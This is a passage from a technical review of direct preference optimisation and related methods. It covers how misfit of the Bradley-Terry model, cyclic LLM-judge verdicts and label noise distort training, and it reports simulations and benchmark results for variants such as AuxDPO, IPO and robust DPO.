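The judge behaves identically in all three rows. A developer who mostly compares the best response with the worst gets a fitted gap of 0.5 between A and B, while one who mostly compares neighbouring responses gets 0.9. More data of the same kind would not bring the two estimates closer together.

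Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items whose true scores ran from −1 to 1. One dataset followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the other, they shifted the win rates so that no set of scores could fit them exactly, but balanced the shifts so that the closest-fitting scores stayed the same. In both datasets, every pair had the same number of comparisons. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the learned scores and the average error in the predicted win rates, in percentage points.

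| Training pairs | Score error, model fits | Score error, misfit | Win-rate error, model fits | Win-rate error, misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The learned scores approached the same target about equally well in both cases. But with the misfit, the predicted win rates stayed far from the true ones, and no amount of data could remove all of that error. A developer who checked only whether the scores converged would miss the misfit. Comparing predicted with observed win rates would reveal it, but only in data that repeat the same pairs.

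The simulation confirms what training converges to. It doesn't show how much a typical misfit distorts the scores, because it was designed to leave the best-fitting scores unchanged.

### A policy that cannot express the scores

Even if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO needs a policy whose implicit rewards can match the judge's scores. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO performs the same kind of projection, again weighted by how often each pair appears, but onto the implicit rewards that the network can produce. A network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards generally can't match the true scores.

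Their three-response example from earlier shows the mechanism. The true scores are 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are then a, −a and 0, with a = βθ. DPO has to match three gaps with this one number:

| Comparison | True gap | Gap the policy can express | Best value of a for this pair alone |
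|---|---|---|---|
| First against second | −1 | 2a | −0.5 |
| Second against third | 2 | −a | −2 |
| First against third | 1 | a | 1 |

Only the comparison of the first and third responses pushes *a* up, which lowers the second response, the best of the three. Whether *a* rises or falls depends on how many comparisons of each kind the data contain. If the other two kinds are equally common, DPO moves *a* in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as either.

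The next table gives the results for β = 1. The DPO rows come from the simulation described earlier.

| Policy | θ | First response | Second response (best) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each kind | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 50 of first against third, 5 of each other kind | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 1.90 |
| Best penalised policy of this form | −1.0 | 9% | 67% | 2.42 |

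In the third row, the policy ranks the first response above the second, although the judge ranks the second higher, and its average score is lower than the starting policy's. Two-stage training would avoid this, assuming the reward model learns the true scores. It would first fit a separate reward model, which can represent the scores 2, 3 and 1, and then find the best policy of the allowed form. The starting policy is one of the candidates and has a penalty of zero, so the chosen policy can't have a lower average score. DPO combines the two steps, so the limits on the policy also limit the scores it can represent.

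Balanced comparisons help, but DPO trained on them can still lower the average score. If the reference policy gives the first response a probability of 87% and the second only 2%, DPO lowers the first probability and raises the second. Because the second response is so rare, most of the freed probability goes to the third, which is the worst. The average score falls slightly, from about 1.90 to 1.87.

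A developer also can't choose safe proportions in advance, because that would require knowing the true scores and how the network ties responses together. Preference datasets are usually far from balanced anyway, because most responses appear in only one pair. In this example, comparing only the best response with the worst would push *a* in the right direction, but only because of how this policy links the three responses.

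### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which gives each response an adjustable offset, δ. The loss adds δ to the implicit reward, so the sum can match scores that the policy cannot express. AuxDPO trains the policy and the offsets together, then discards the offsets.

Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that wouldn't alter the outcome of two-stage training if someone added them to the true scores. Near the reference policy, this means

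average of δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) over responses from π_ref = 0

where ∇log π_ref(y|x) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the log-probability of y. In the example, the restriction requires the first two responses to have the same offset. The true scores 2, 3 and 1 then split in only one way, into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. All three win rates fit exactly, so the proportions of the data no longer matter. With β = 1 this gives θ = −0.5, which is also what AuxDPO reached in the lopsided simulation. It raised the best response to 51% and the average score to 2.20.

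That moves θ in the right direction, but only halfway to its best value, about −1.0. The theory behind AuxDPO approximates the policy near the reference and is accurate when β is large, but many recipes use a β of 0.5 or less.

The guarantee is weaker still for real networks. In theory, every possible response has an offset, but in practice AuxDPO has only two offsets for each training pair. The restriction contains one equation for each trainable parameter, usually far more than there are offsets, so enforcing it exactly would typically force every offset to zero. For large models, AuxDPO instead penalizes violations of the restriction, with a weight the developer has to choose.

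Even so, it did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B either on UltraFeedback or on pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They then measured the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages the chosen response from losing probability.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
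|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did best in most of the other tests, which measured whether the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. These tests covered two smaller models and a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. The exception was the smaller Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, where IPO did better.

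These large gains are stronger evidence for the method than for the explanation. The experiments don't measure how badly DPO's implicit rewards misfit the true scores, so the extra parameters may help for some other reason. The gains also depend on the penalty weight. The reported results use the value that scored highest on the benchmarks themselves, and in one test with the smaller Llama model, AuxDPO only matched DPO at the worst of the four values tried. For the 8B model, AuxDPO also used nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the processors.

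### When DPO matches two-stage training

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a different limit on DPO, which would apply even to a policy that can express any scores. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage method.) It claims that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if every training pair satisfies

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

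The reference policy may favour the rejected response, but only by a log-ratio smaller than the reward gap divided by β. This condition comes from the best penalised policy, whose log-ratio of chosen to rejected probability equals the reference policy's plus the reward gap over β. If the condition fails, the best penalised policy gives the rejected response at least as much probability as the chosen one.

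In the previous section's example, the reference policy made B four times as likely as A, although A scored one point more. With β = 1, the left side is −1.39 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. What DPO does depends on the labels:

- If A wins 73% of the comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest at the same policy that two-stage training finds, although the condition fails.
- If A wins every comparison, DPO keeps pushing A up without limit. It would do the same if the reference policy had favoured A and the condition had held.

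For a policy that can express the scores, whether DPO and RLHF agree depends on whether the verdicts vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, not on whether the condition holds. The appendix of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* states that the algebra behind DPO holds with or without the condition. The paper's proof that the methods diverge when the condition fails counts each pair in one direction only, which amounts to assuming that the labels are certain. Its proof that they agree when the condition holds relies on win rates that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

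The condition is still useful for identifying pairs for which even ideal training would leave the rejected response at least as likely as the chosen one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy, a version of UltraFeedback as the data and β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs met it. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. The gap therefore had almost no effect on which pairs met the condition, and the 45.5% mostly measures how often the reference policy already assigned the rejected response a higher probability, which can depend heavily on length.

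A developer who wants the chosen response to end up more likely in absolute terms has to change the objective. The paper's method, Constrained Preference Optimization or CPO, adds a margin to the DPO loss, so that the chosen response has to gain more before the loss becomes small. On AlpacaEval 2, it had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger when the reference policy was poor. In one test, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran each method on the remaining pairs:

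| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A newer judge model scored this second test, so its win rates aren't comparable with the first pair of figures. Within the test, CPO led by 8 to 12 points. This lead is a reason to prefer a margin when the reference policy is bad, since the DPO objective penalises moving away from that policy. It doesn't show that the condition causes the difference, because the share of failing pairs rose by only seven points across the three rows and DPO's win rate did not fall steadily with it.

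## Cyclic and pooled judgments that no single score can represent

### Hard cycles and soft violations

A judge that gives a separate verdict on each pair might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for tone. A developer who labels pairs from one stored set of scores can't produce such a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C.

In a hard cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time, so no ranking agrees with all three win rates. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from soft non-transitivity, where the order can be consistent but the log-odds for A over B and B over C don't sum to the log-odds for A over C. The previous section's judge, which picks the better response 73% of the time in every pair, is an example of soft non-transitivity because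 its log-odds for A over C are 1 instead of 2.

### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure both failures with one quantity. For three responses to a prompt, they add up the log-odds around the loop:

curl = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A)

If the win rates come from scores, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A sum to (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A), which is zero. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over three responses drawn independently from the source of the training responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, which is equivalent to the previous section's condition that odds must multiply. Its size measures how far the win rates are from meeting that condition.

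It also limits how well DPO can do. Let the excess loss be the lowest loss that any allowed set of scores can reach, minus the loss of a predictor that can give each pair any win rate. Wills and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≤ approximation error + (triangle-curl) / 24

The approximation error shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but the second term depends only on the judge and on which responses the data contain. If all the true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, there is also a floor:

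excess loss ≥ (δ² / 6) · (triangle-curl)

A larger model therefore can't remove the loss caused by inconsistent verdicts. The table shows the size of the effect for three judges, assuming that A, B and C are equally common and that both responses in a pair are drawn independently.

| Judge | Sum around the loop | Triangle-curl | Upper bound on excess loss | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
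| Noisy, with scores of 9, 8 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the better response 73% of the time in every pair | 1 | 0.22 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Three-way cycle at 90% | 6.6 | 9.7 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The soft violation adds very little loss, and the cycle adds over 30 times as much. The bounds for the cycle are loose, since the lower bound is only about 0.016.

The theory excludes labels with probability 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. Triangle-curl is also hard to measure, because estimating it requires repeated comparisons of at least three responses to the same prompt. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triangles. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work.

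### A three-way cycle at 90%

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and each pair is compared equally often. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each response here wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, or half overall, which is what equal scores predict.

The implicit rewards are then equal too, so the best DPO policy is the reference policy for any β. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would lead to the same policy, even though the verdicts here were strong and repeatable. The ranking A over B over C would have agreed with 63% of the labels, but equal rewards give a lower loss.

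This balance depends on equal counts. The next table shows the best DPO policy for other mixtures of comparisons, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response probability one third.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| 50%, 50%, none | 89% | 10% | 1% |

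The judge is the same in every row, but the response that ranks first is the one whose losing comparison is rare in the data. A loses only to C, so A ranks first when the developer seldom compares the two. A recipe that keeps one pair per prompt determines which response ranks first by accident, and the resulting dataset doesn't show the cycle.

### How often AI judges cycle

Measured cycle rates need a baseline because noise alone can produce cycles. The three pairwise comparisons among three responses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picked winners at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. If a judge followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 9, 8 and 7 and one noisy verdict per pair, about 13% of triples would still be cycles, although the underlying win rates contain no cycle.

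Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by using the judge's probabilities instead of single verdicts. They used AlpacaEval instructions and four groups of three models, which were far apart in quality in some groups and close in others. The judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and they averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23% in every group, close to the rate coin tosses would produce.

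Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions left no hard cycles among 20 models. That is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for DPO, which trains on individual prompts.

Studies from 2026 mostly find low rates, although their methods differ:

- Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news documents. On coherence, between 0.8% of triples (Llama-3.1-70B) and 4.1% (Mistral-Small-3.1) were cycles.
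- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used 200 science articles, four summaries of each, and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They counted a triple only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of those triples were cycles, and four of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout had none.
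- Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested long answers to open questions and report rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They treated a triple as untestable if one answer had already won both its comparisons, which probably makes these rates higher than a share of all triples would be.

The low rates found by Zarei and colleagues cover only the triples on which every verdict agreed in both orders, which were 117 to 365 out of 800. The judges' verdicts on those triples were almost always consistent with each other, but most triples were excluded because at least one verdict changed with the order.

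Gupta and Kumar emphasize that 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion, and they take this as a sign that low average rates hide serious inconsistency. These percentages are high partly because each document has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples were cycles, spread evenly and independently, about 36% of documents would have at least one. The judge with that rate had cycles in 33% of documents. The evidence that cycles are concentrated in certain documents is better for Mistral-Small-3.1, where 30% of one document's triples were cycles while half the documents had none.

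### Indecision and real conflict

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most apparent intransitivity is indecision about close pairs. They had six small judges compare school texts and student essays that humans had already rated, with each pair in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they counted it as a tie. They then sorted the violations by type:

| Pattern | Share of triples, across judges and datasets |
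|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.0% in all 12 cases |
| A beats B, B beats C, C ties with A | 0% to 4.9% |
| A ties with B, B ties with C, but A and C differ | 3.6% to 29.3% |

The last pattern is compatible with a single score. If A, B and C score 9, 8.4 and 7.8 and the judge can only detect gaps of 1 or more, it will prefer A to C and call the other two pairs ties. The violation rate did not reliably indicate how well a judge ranked the texts. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B had violations in 27% of triples and GPT-5.4-nano in 11%, but their rankings matched the human one about equally well. Brocai and Becker also cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that attributes 85–90% of violations to ties.

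Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-4-Turbo, whose violations of transitivity were most common when it compared similar models. A cycle among three nearly equal responses does little harm, because the policy can't go far wrong by favouring any of them. But a test that turns every unstable verdict into a tie will also remove some cycles present in the raw labels. Also, both datasets in Brocai and Becker's study are educational texts with a fairly clear quality scale.

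Conflict is more likely when the labels mix criteria. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, built such labels from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated on several attributes. For each pair among four responses, they picked one attribute at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win rate. After filtering, they had 118 prompts with cycles and 4,924 with strongly consistent preferences. Even random switching between criteria produced few cycles, perhaps because a response that rates well on one attribute often rates well on the others.

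Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, where people judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
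|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model uses one score for two standards, and its input doesn't indicate which standard applied to each pair. The experiment shows that conflicting criteria can have consequences even when the fitted scores form an orderly ranking, though it doesn't measure cycles.

### How consistent judges can form a cycle

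Pooled verdicts can cycle even when every judge in the pool is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voting in 1785. The three columns of scores in this example could come from three judges or from one judge's ratings on three criteria.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5.3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.3 |

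Three responses can rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on tone. If each criterion counts as one vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three responses the same score.

The mean ratings distinguish A from the others because A's lead on accuracy is much larger than the other differences. If a developer averages the ratings before forming pairs, as Tunstall and colleagues did with UltraFeedback, the ranking reflects that lead and can't contain a cycle. Taking a separate vote on each pair discards the size of the lead and may create a cycle.

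Pooling consistent judges can produce only fairly weak cycles. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. They can all be 67%, as in this example, but a cycle with all three at 90% requires a judge whose standard changes from pair to pair.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the model's input, such as which judge gave it or which criterion applied. They prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, scores fitted to the pooled labels rank the responses by Borda count, a response's average win rate against all the responses.

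The reason is the same as in the 90% cycle. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted wins of each response match its actual wins:

sum over b of σ(s_a − s_b) = sum over b of P(a beats b)

The left side rises with s_a, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Every response in the cycle has the same Borda count, so all the scores are equal.

The Borda count can rank a response above one that most judges prefer. Suppose three judges out of five rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C every time. B's average win rate against the other two responses is 70% and A's is 60%, so the fitted score puts B first, though A would come first if C were not in the data.

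Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking can also differ from the ranking by average utility, which is how much judges value a response on average. This can happen even when a majority favours the response with the higher average in every pair. They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But the two rankings agree if the hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. Ordinary disagreement between similar judges may come close to this condition, but a split between judges of helpfulness and judges of harmlessness doesn't, because they disagree most about responses that comply with harmful requests.

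One remedy is to learn the spread of opinions as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each response a distribution of possible scores. When they ranked responses by the 1% quantile, near the bottom of that distribution, one version preferred the harmful response on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model trained on the same combined labels. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points lower than the ordinary model's. Ranking this way avoids responses on which the standards disagree, which is useful if one standard is safety but overcautious if the judges merely have different tastes.

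### Filtering out cycles

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, remove verdicts that don't fit a consistent order. They collected answers from 14 models to each question and had Qwen2.5-Max compare every pair in both orders, treating verdicts that changed with the order as ties. Their filter has three steps:

1. Find groups of responses in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other and back.
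2. Rank the responses in each group by their number of wins.
3. Keep only the verdicts that agree with this ranking.

Filtering removed about 20% of the data. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on the filtered verdicts instead of the full set reduced the average share of responses in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. These figures are far higher than the cycle rates above because they count every response in a group, and ties can link responses into a group. Removing a random 20% of the data had no similar effect, so the improvement came from which verdicts the filter removed and not from the smaller dataset.

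The judges became more consistent, but their agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Gupta and Kumar got a similar result when they repaired the rankings instead of the training data. They searched for the order that contradicted the fewest verdicts. Compared with a ranking by simple win rate, this order agreed more with the human ranking for one judge, less for another and equally for two.

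Yu and colleagues trained judges, so their results don't show whether filtering helps a DPO policy. The method suggests that the benefit would be limited. In a pure three-way cycle, all three responses have the same number of wins, so the filter drops all the verdicts and the policy gets no signal from them. DPO already learns no preference among the three responses if each verdict appears equally often in the training data. Filtering would help when the counts are unequal, which would otherwise lead DPO to favor one response. If the cycle comes from a real conflict between criteria, filtering also removes the evidence of that conflict.

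### Optimising win rates instead of a score

IPO does not assume that the verdicts come from an underlying score for each response, because it maximises a response's average win rate directly. But that average still depends on which other responses it is compared with. The next table uses the same five judges, who ranked the responses A, B, C or B, C, A, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third.

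| Method and sampling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, every pair equally common | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| IPO, responses equally common | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| IPO, 45% A, 45% B and 10% C | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| Nash policy | 64% | 31% | 5% |

IPO puts A first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that for every fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to put the majority's favourite first. Whenever a majority favourite exists, IPO does put it first under some sampling distribution, but choosing that distribution requires already knowing the preferences. They also construct preferences with a consistent majority order that IPO can't reproduce under any sampling distribution that includes every response.

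IPO preserves the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition, but the size of the gaps still depends on the sampling. With scores of 9, 8 and 3 for A, B and C, a noisy judge and β = 0.1, IPO makes A 4.7 times as likely as B if the three responses are equally common in the data. If C makes up 90% of the sampled responses, the ratio is only 1.3, because A and B both beat C nearly every time. DPO's fitted gap doesn't depend on the sampling when a single score fits the preferences, as it does here, so switching to win rates gives up that advantage.

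The alternative is to compare each response with others from the policy being trained. In the game behind Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is its policy's win rate against the other's, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, plus the other player's penalty. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the solution to IPO if both responses in each pair come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. The formula for IPO's best policy still applies, but each response's average win rate is measured against the policy's own responses.

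In the five-judge example, this policy rarely writes C, so B gains little from beating it. For the 90% cycle with a uniform reference policy, the Nash policy is again one third each, but here the equal mixture is justified because it wins half the time against any opponent, whereas a policy that favours one response loses to the response that beats it. The Nash policy differs from DPO's when the reference policy is uneven. If the reference gives A 60% and the others 20% each, DPO with equal counts leaves it unchanged, although a model that always wrote C would beat it 66% of the time. A Nash policy with a small β moves close to equal shares.

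The Nash policy does not depend on a fixed dataset, but it still depends on the reference policy through the penalty. If the reference policy in the five-judge example gives C a probability of 90% and A and B 5% each, the equilibrium with β = 0.1 gives A 32%, B 42%, and C 26%. The method also requires a judge or preference model that can compare new responses throughout training, which rules out training on a fixed set of synthetic pairs.

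Reaching the equilibrium can also be difficult. Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds of IPO in which the latest policy supplies the responses for the next round. For the 90% cycle, with a fixed uniform reference policy and all responses coming from the latest policy, their condition implies that training won't settle if β is below about 0.23. Instead, the policy favours A, then the response that beats A, and so on. If the latest policy also replaces the reference policy after every round, no value of β prevents this.

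They ran these dynamics on the HelpSteer preferences, using exact updates to a policy over four responses instead of a language model. On prompts with cyclic preferences, the policy oscillated more on average when updates were larger or the reference policy followed the latest policy more closely. Keeping the reference policy fixed, mixing in responses from a fixed source and using a larger β all helped stabilise training. On prompts with strongly consistent preferences, the same aggressive settings concentrated nearly all the probability on the top response.

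## Random errors and systematic bias in the labels

### Three meanings of noise

Even when a judge has one consistent scale, some of its labels can be wrong. Papers on preference data use the word noise for at least three things, which affect training differently:

- Close calls: the judge's verdict varies more when the gap between two responses is small, which is what lets training recover the gap.
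- Random flips: a fixed share of the labels comes out reversed, however large the gap is.
- Bias: the judge favours something irrelevant, such as length or position, and does so every time.

The table applies each of these to A, B and C, which have true scores of 9, 8 and 3. The biased judge adds two points to B because B is longer. The bracketed numbers are the log-odds, which a developer would read as the score gap.

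| Comparison | Close calls only | Close calls and 10% random flips | Close calls and a bias towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73% (1) | 68% (0.78) | 27% (−1) |
| B against C | 99.3% (5) | 89.5% (2.14) | 99.9% (7) |
| A against C | 99.75% (6) | 89.8% (2.18) | 99.75% (6) |

### Flips at a fixed rate

If a share ε of the labels flips at random, a true win rate p becomes

p′ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

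With ε = 10%, no win rate can exceed 90%, so no inferred gap can exceed log 9, or about 2.2. The order of the responses stays the same, but the gap between A and B shrinks by 22% and the gap between A and C by 64%. The inferred gaps are also inconsistent. The gap from A to B (0.78) and the gap from B to C (2.14) sum to 2.92, but the gap from A to C is 2.18. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these win rates exactly, even though the judge follows the model perfectly before the errors are added.

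If the data compare each pair equally often, the closest fit has gaps of 0.65, 1.87 and 2.52. With β = 2 and a uniform reference policy, DPO then gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 36% and 14%, instead of 60%, 37% and 3%. The largest error is for C, the bad response, which becomes almost five times as likely as it should be. Lowering β doesn't fix this, because the flips compress some gaps more than others. With β = 1.3, the ratio of A to B is correct, but C still gets 8%.

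When labels come from sorting fixed scores, random flips make the labels vary but add no information about the size of the score gap. If 10% of labels are flipped, every pair has a win rate of 90% and an apparent gap of 2.2 in log-odds, whether the scores were 9 and 8 or 9 and 3.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows ε can undo the flips by solving the formula for p:

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

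Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this correction into the loss. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L_rev the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Robust DPO minimises

( (1 − ε) · L − ε · L_rev ) / (1 − 2ε)

When 10% of the labels are flipped at random (ε = 10%), the corrected loss is 1.125 times the DPO loss on the given label minus 0.125 times the DPO loss on the reversed label. Its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct labels.

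An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting them, with weights of 1 − ε and ε. This keeps the gap finite for a pair with a single label. But on win rates that already include flips, it in effect flips the labels a second time, and the inferred gaps in the example shrink further, to 0.61, 1.49 and 1.51.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of policies, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, or 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%. The correction is also fragile for large gaps. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 11%, the corrected win rate of A over C is 101%, which no finite gap can match. The corrected win rate also exceeds 100% for a pair that appears only once. Such a pair's weight in robust DPO never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so training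 keeps pushing the gap wider, however large it gets.

In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews on 10,000 pairs, using a sentiment classifier's scores as the ground truth. They flipped 40% of the labels and gave robust DPO the correct flip rate. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. This is the most favourable case for robust DPO, because the flips matched its assumption that all pairs have the same known flip rate, regardless of the content of the responses.

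### Estimating which labels are wrong

In principle, the flip rate can be calculated from the data. In the running example, 10% is the only rate at which the three corrected gaps add up. But synthetic datasets rarely contain the repeated comparisons this calculation needs. Other methods use the model being trained to flag labels that look wrong.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while training the policy. An annotator's reliability η is the probability that one of its labels is correct. Training repeats three steps:

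1. For each label, take the probability p that the current policy's implicit rewards give to the labelled order, and compute the confidence w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
2. Train on the label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w.
3. Move η towards the average confidence in that annotator's labels.

Suppose η is 0.9 and the model already has the right gaps. A label that puts B over A gets a confidence of 77%, since B is often preferred to A even without labeling errors. A label that puts C over A gets 2%, so training in effect reverses it. These probabilities are correct only if the model's gaps are right. The paper's proof that η converges to its true value assumes a perfectly calibrated model.

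The method also assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every pair. The main experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and treated all labels as coming from one annotator, so in effect they estimated a single flip rate. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Conservative DPO (label smoothing) | 29.7% | 41.3% |
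| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The seven-point gain for Mistral depends heavily on the starting value of η. It came from starting at 0.9, while the three other values gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of less than three points. Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, where 227 people supplied the labels, each with a separate reliability. There, the gains over DPO were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

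*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own reliability and proves a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. If the true gap d is known and a flip is as likely as not, the best possible guess about whether a single label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for A against B and 0.25% for A against C. Finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of the order of log n, which is about 11 for the 61,100 training pairs in the binarised UltraFeedback data.

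RW-DPO keeps a label at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it. In the experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of flipped labels. Robust and conservative DPO were given the true flip rate. A reward model compared each trained model's responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

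| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

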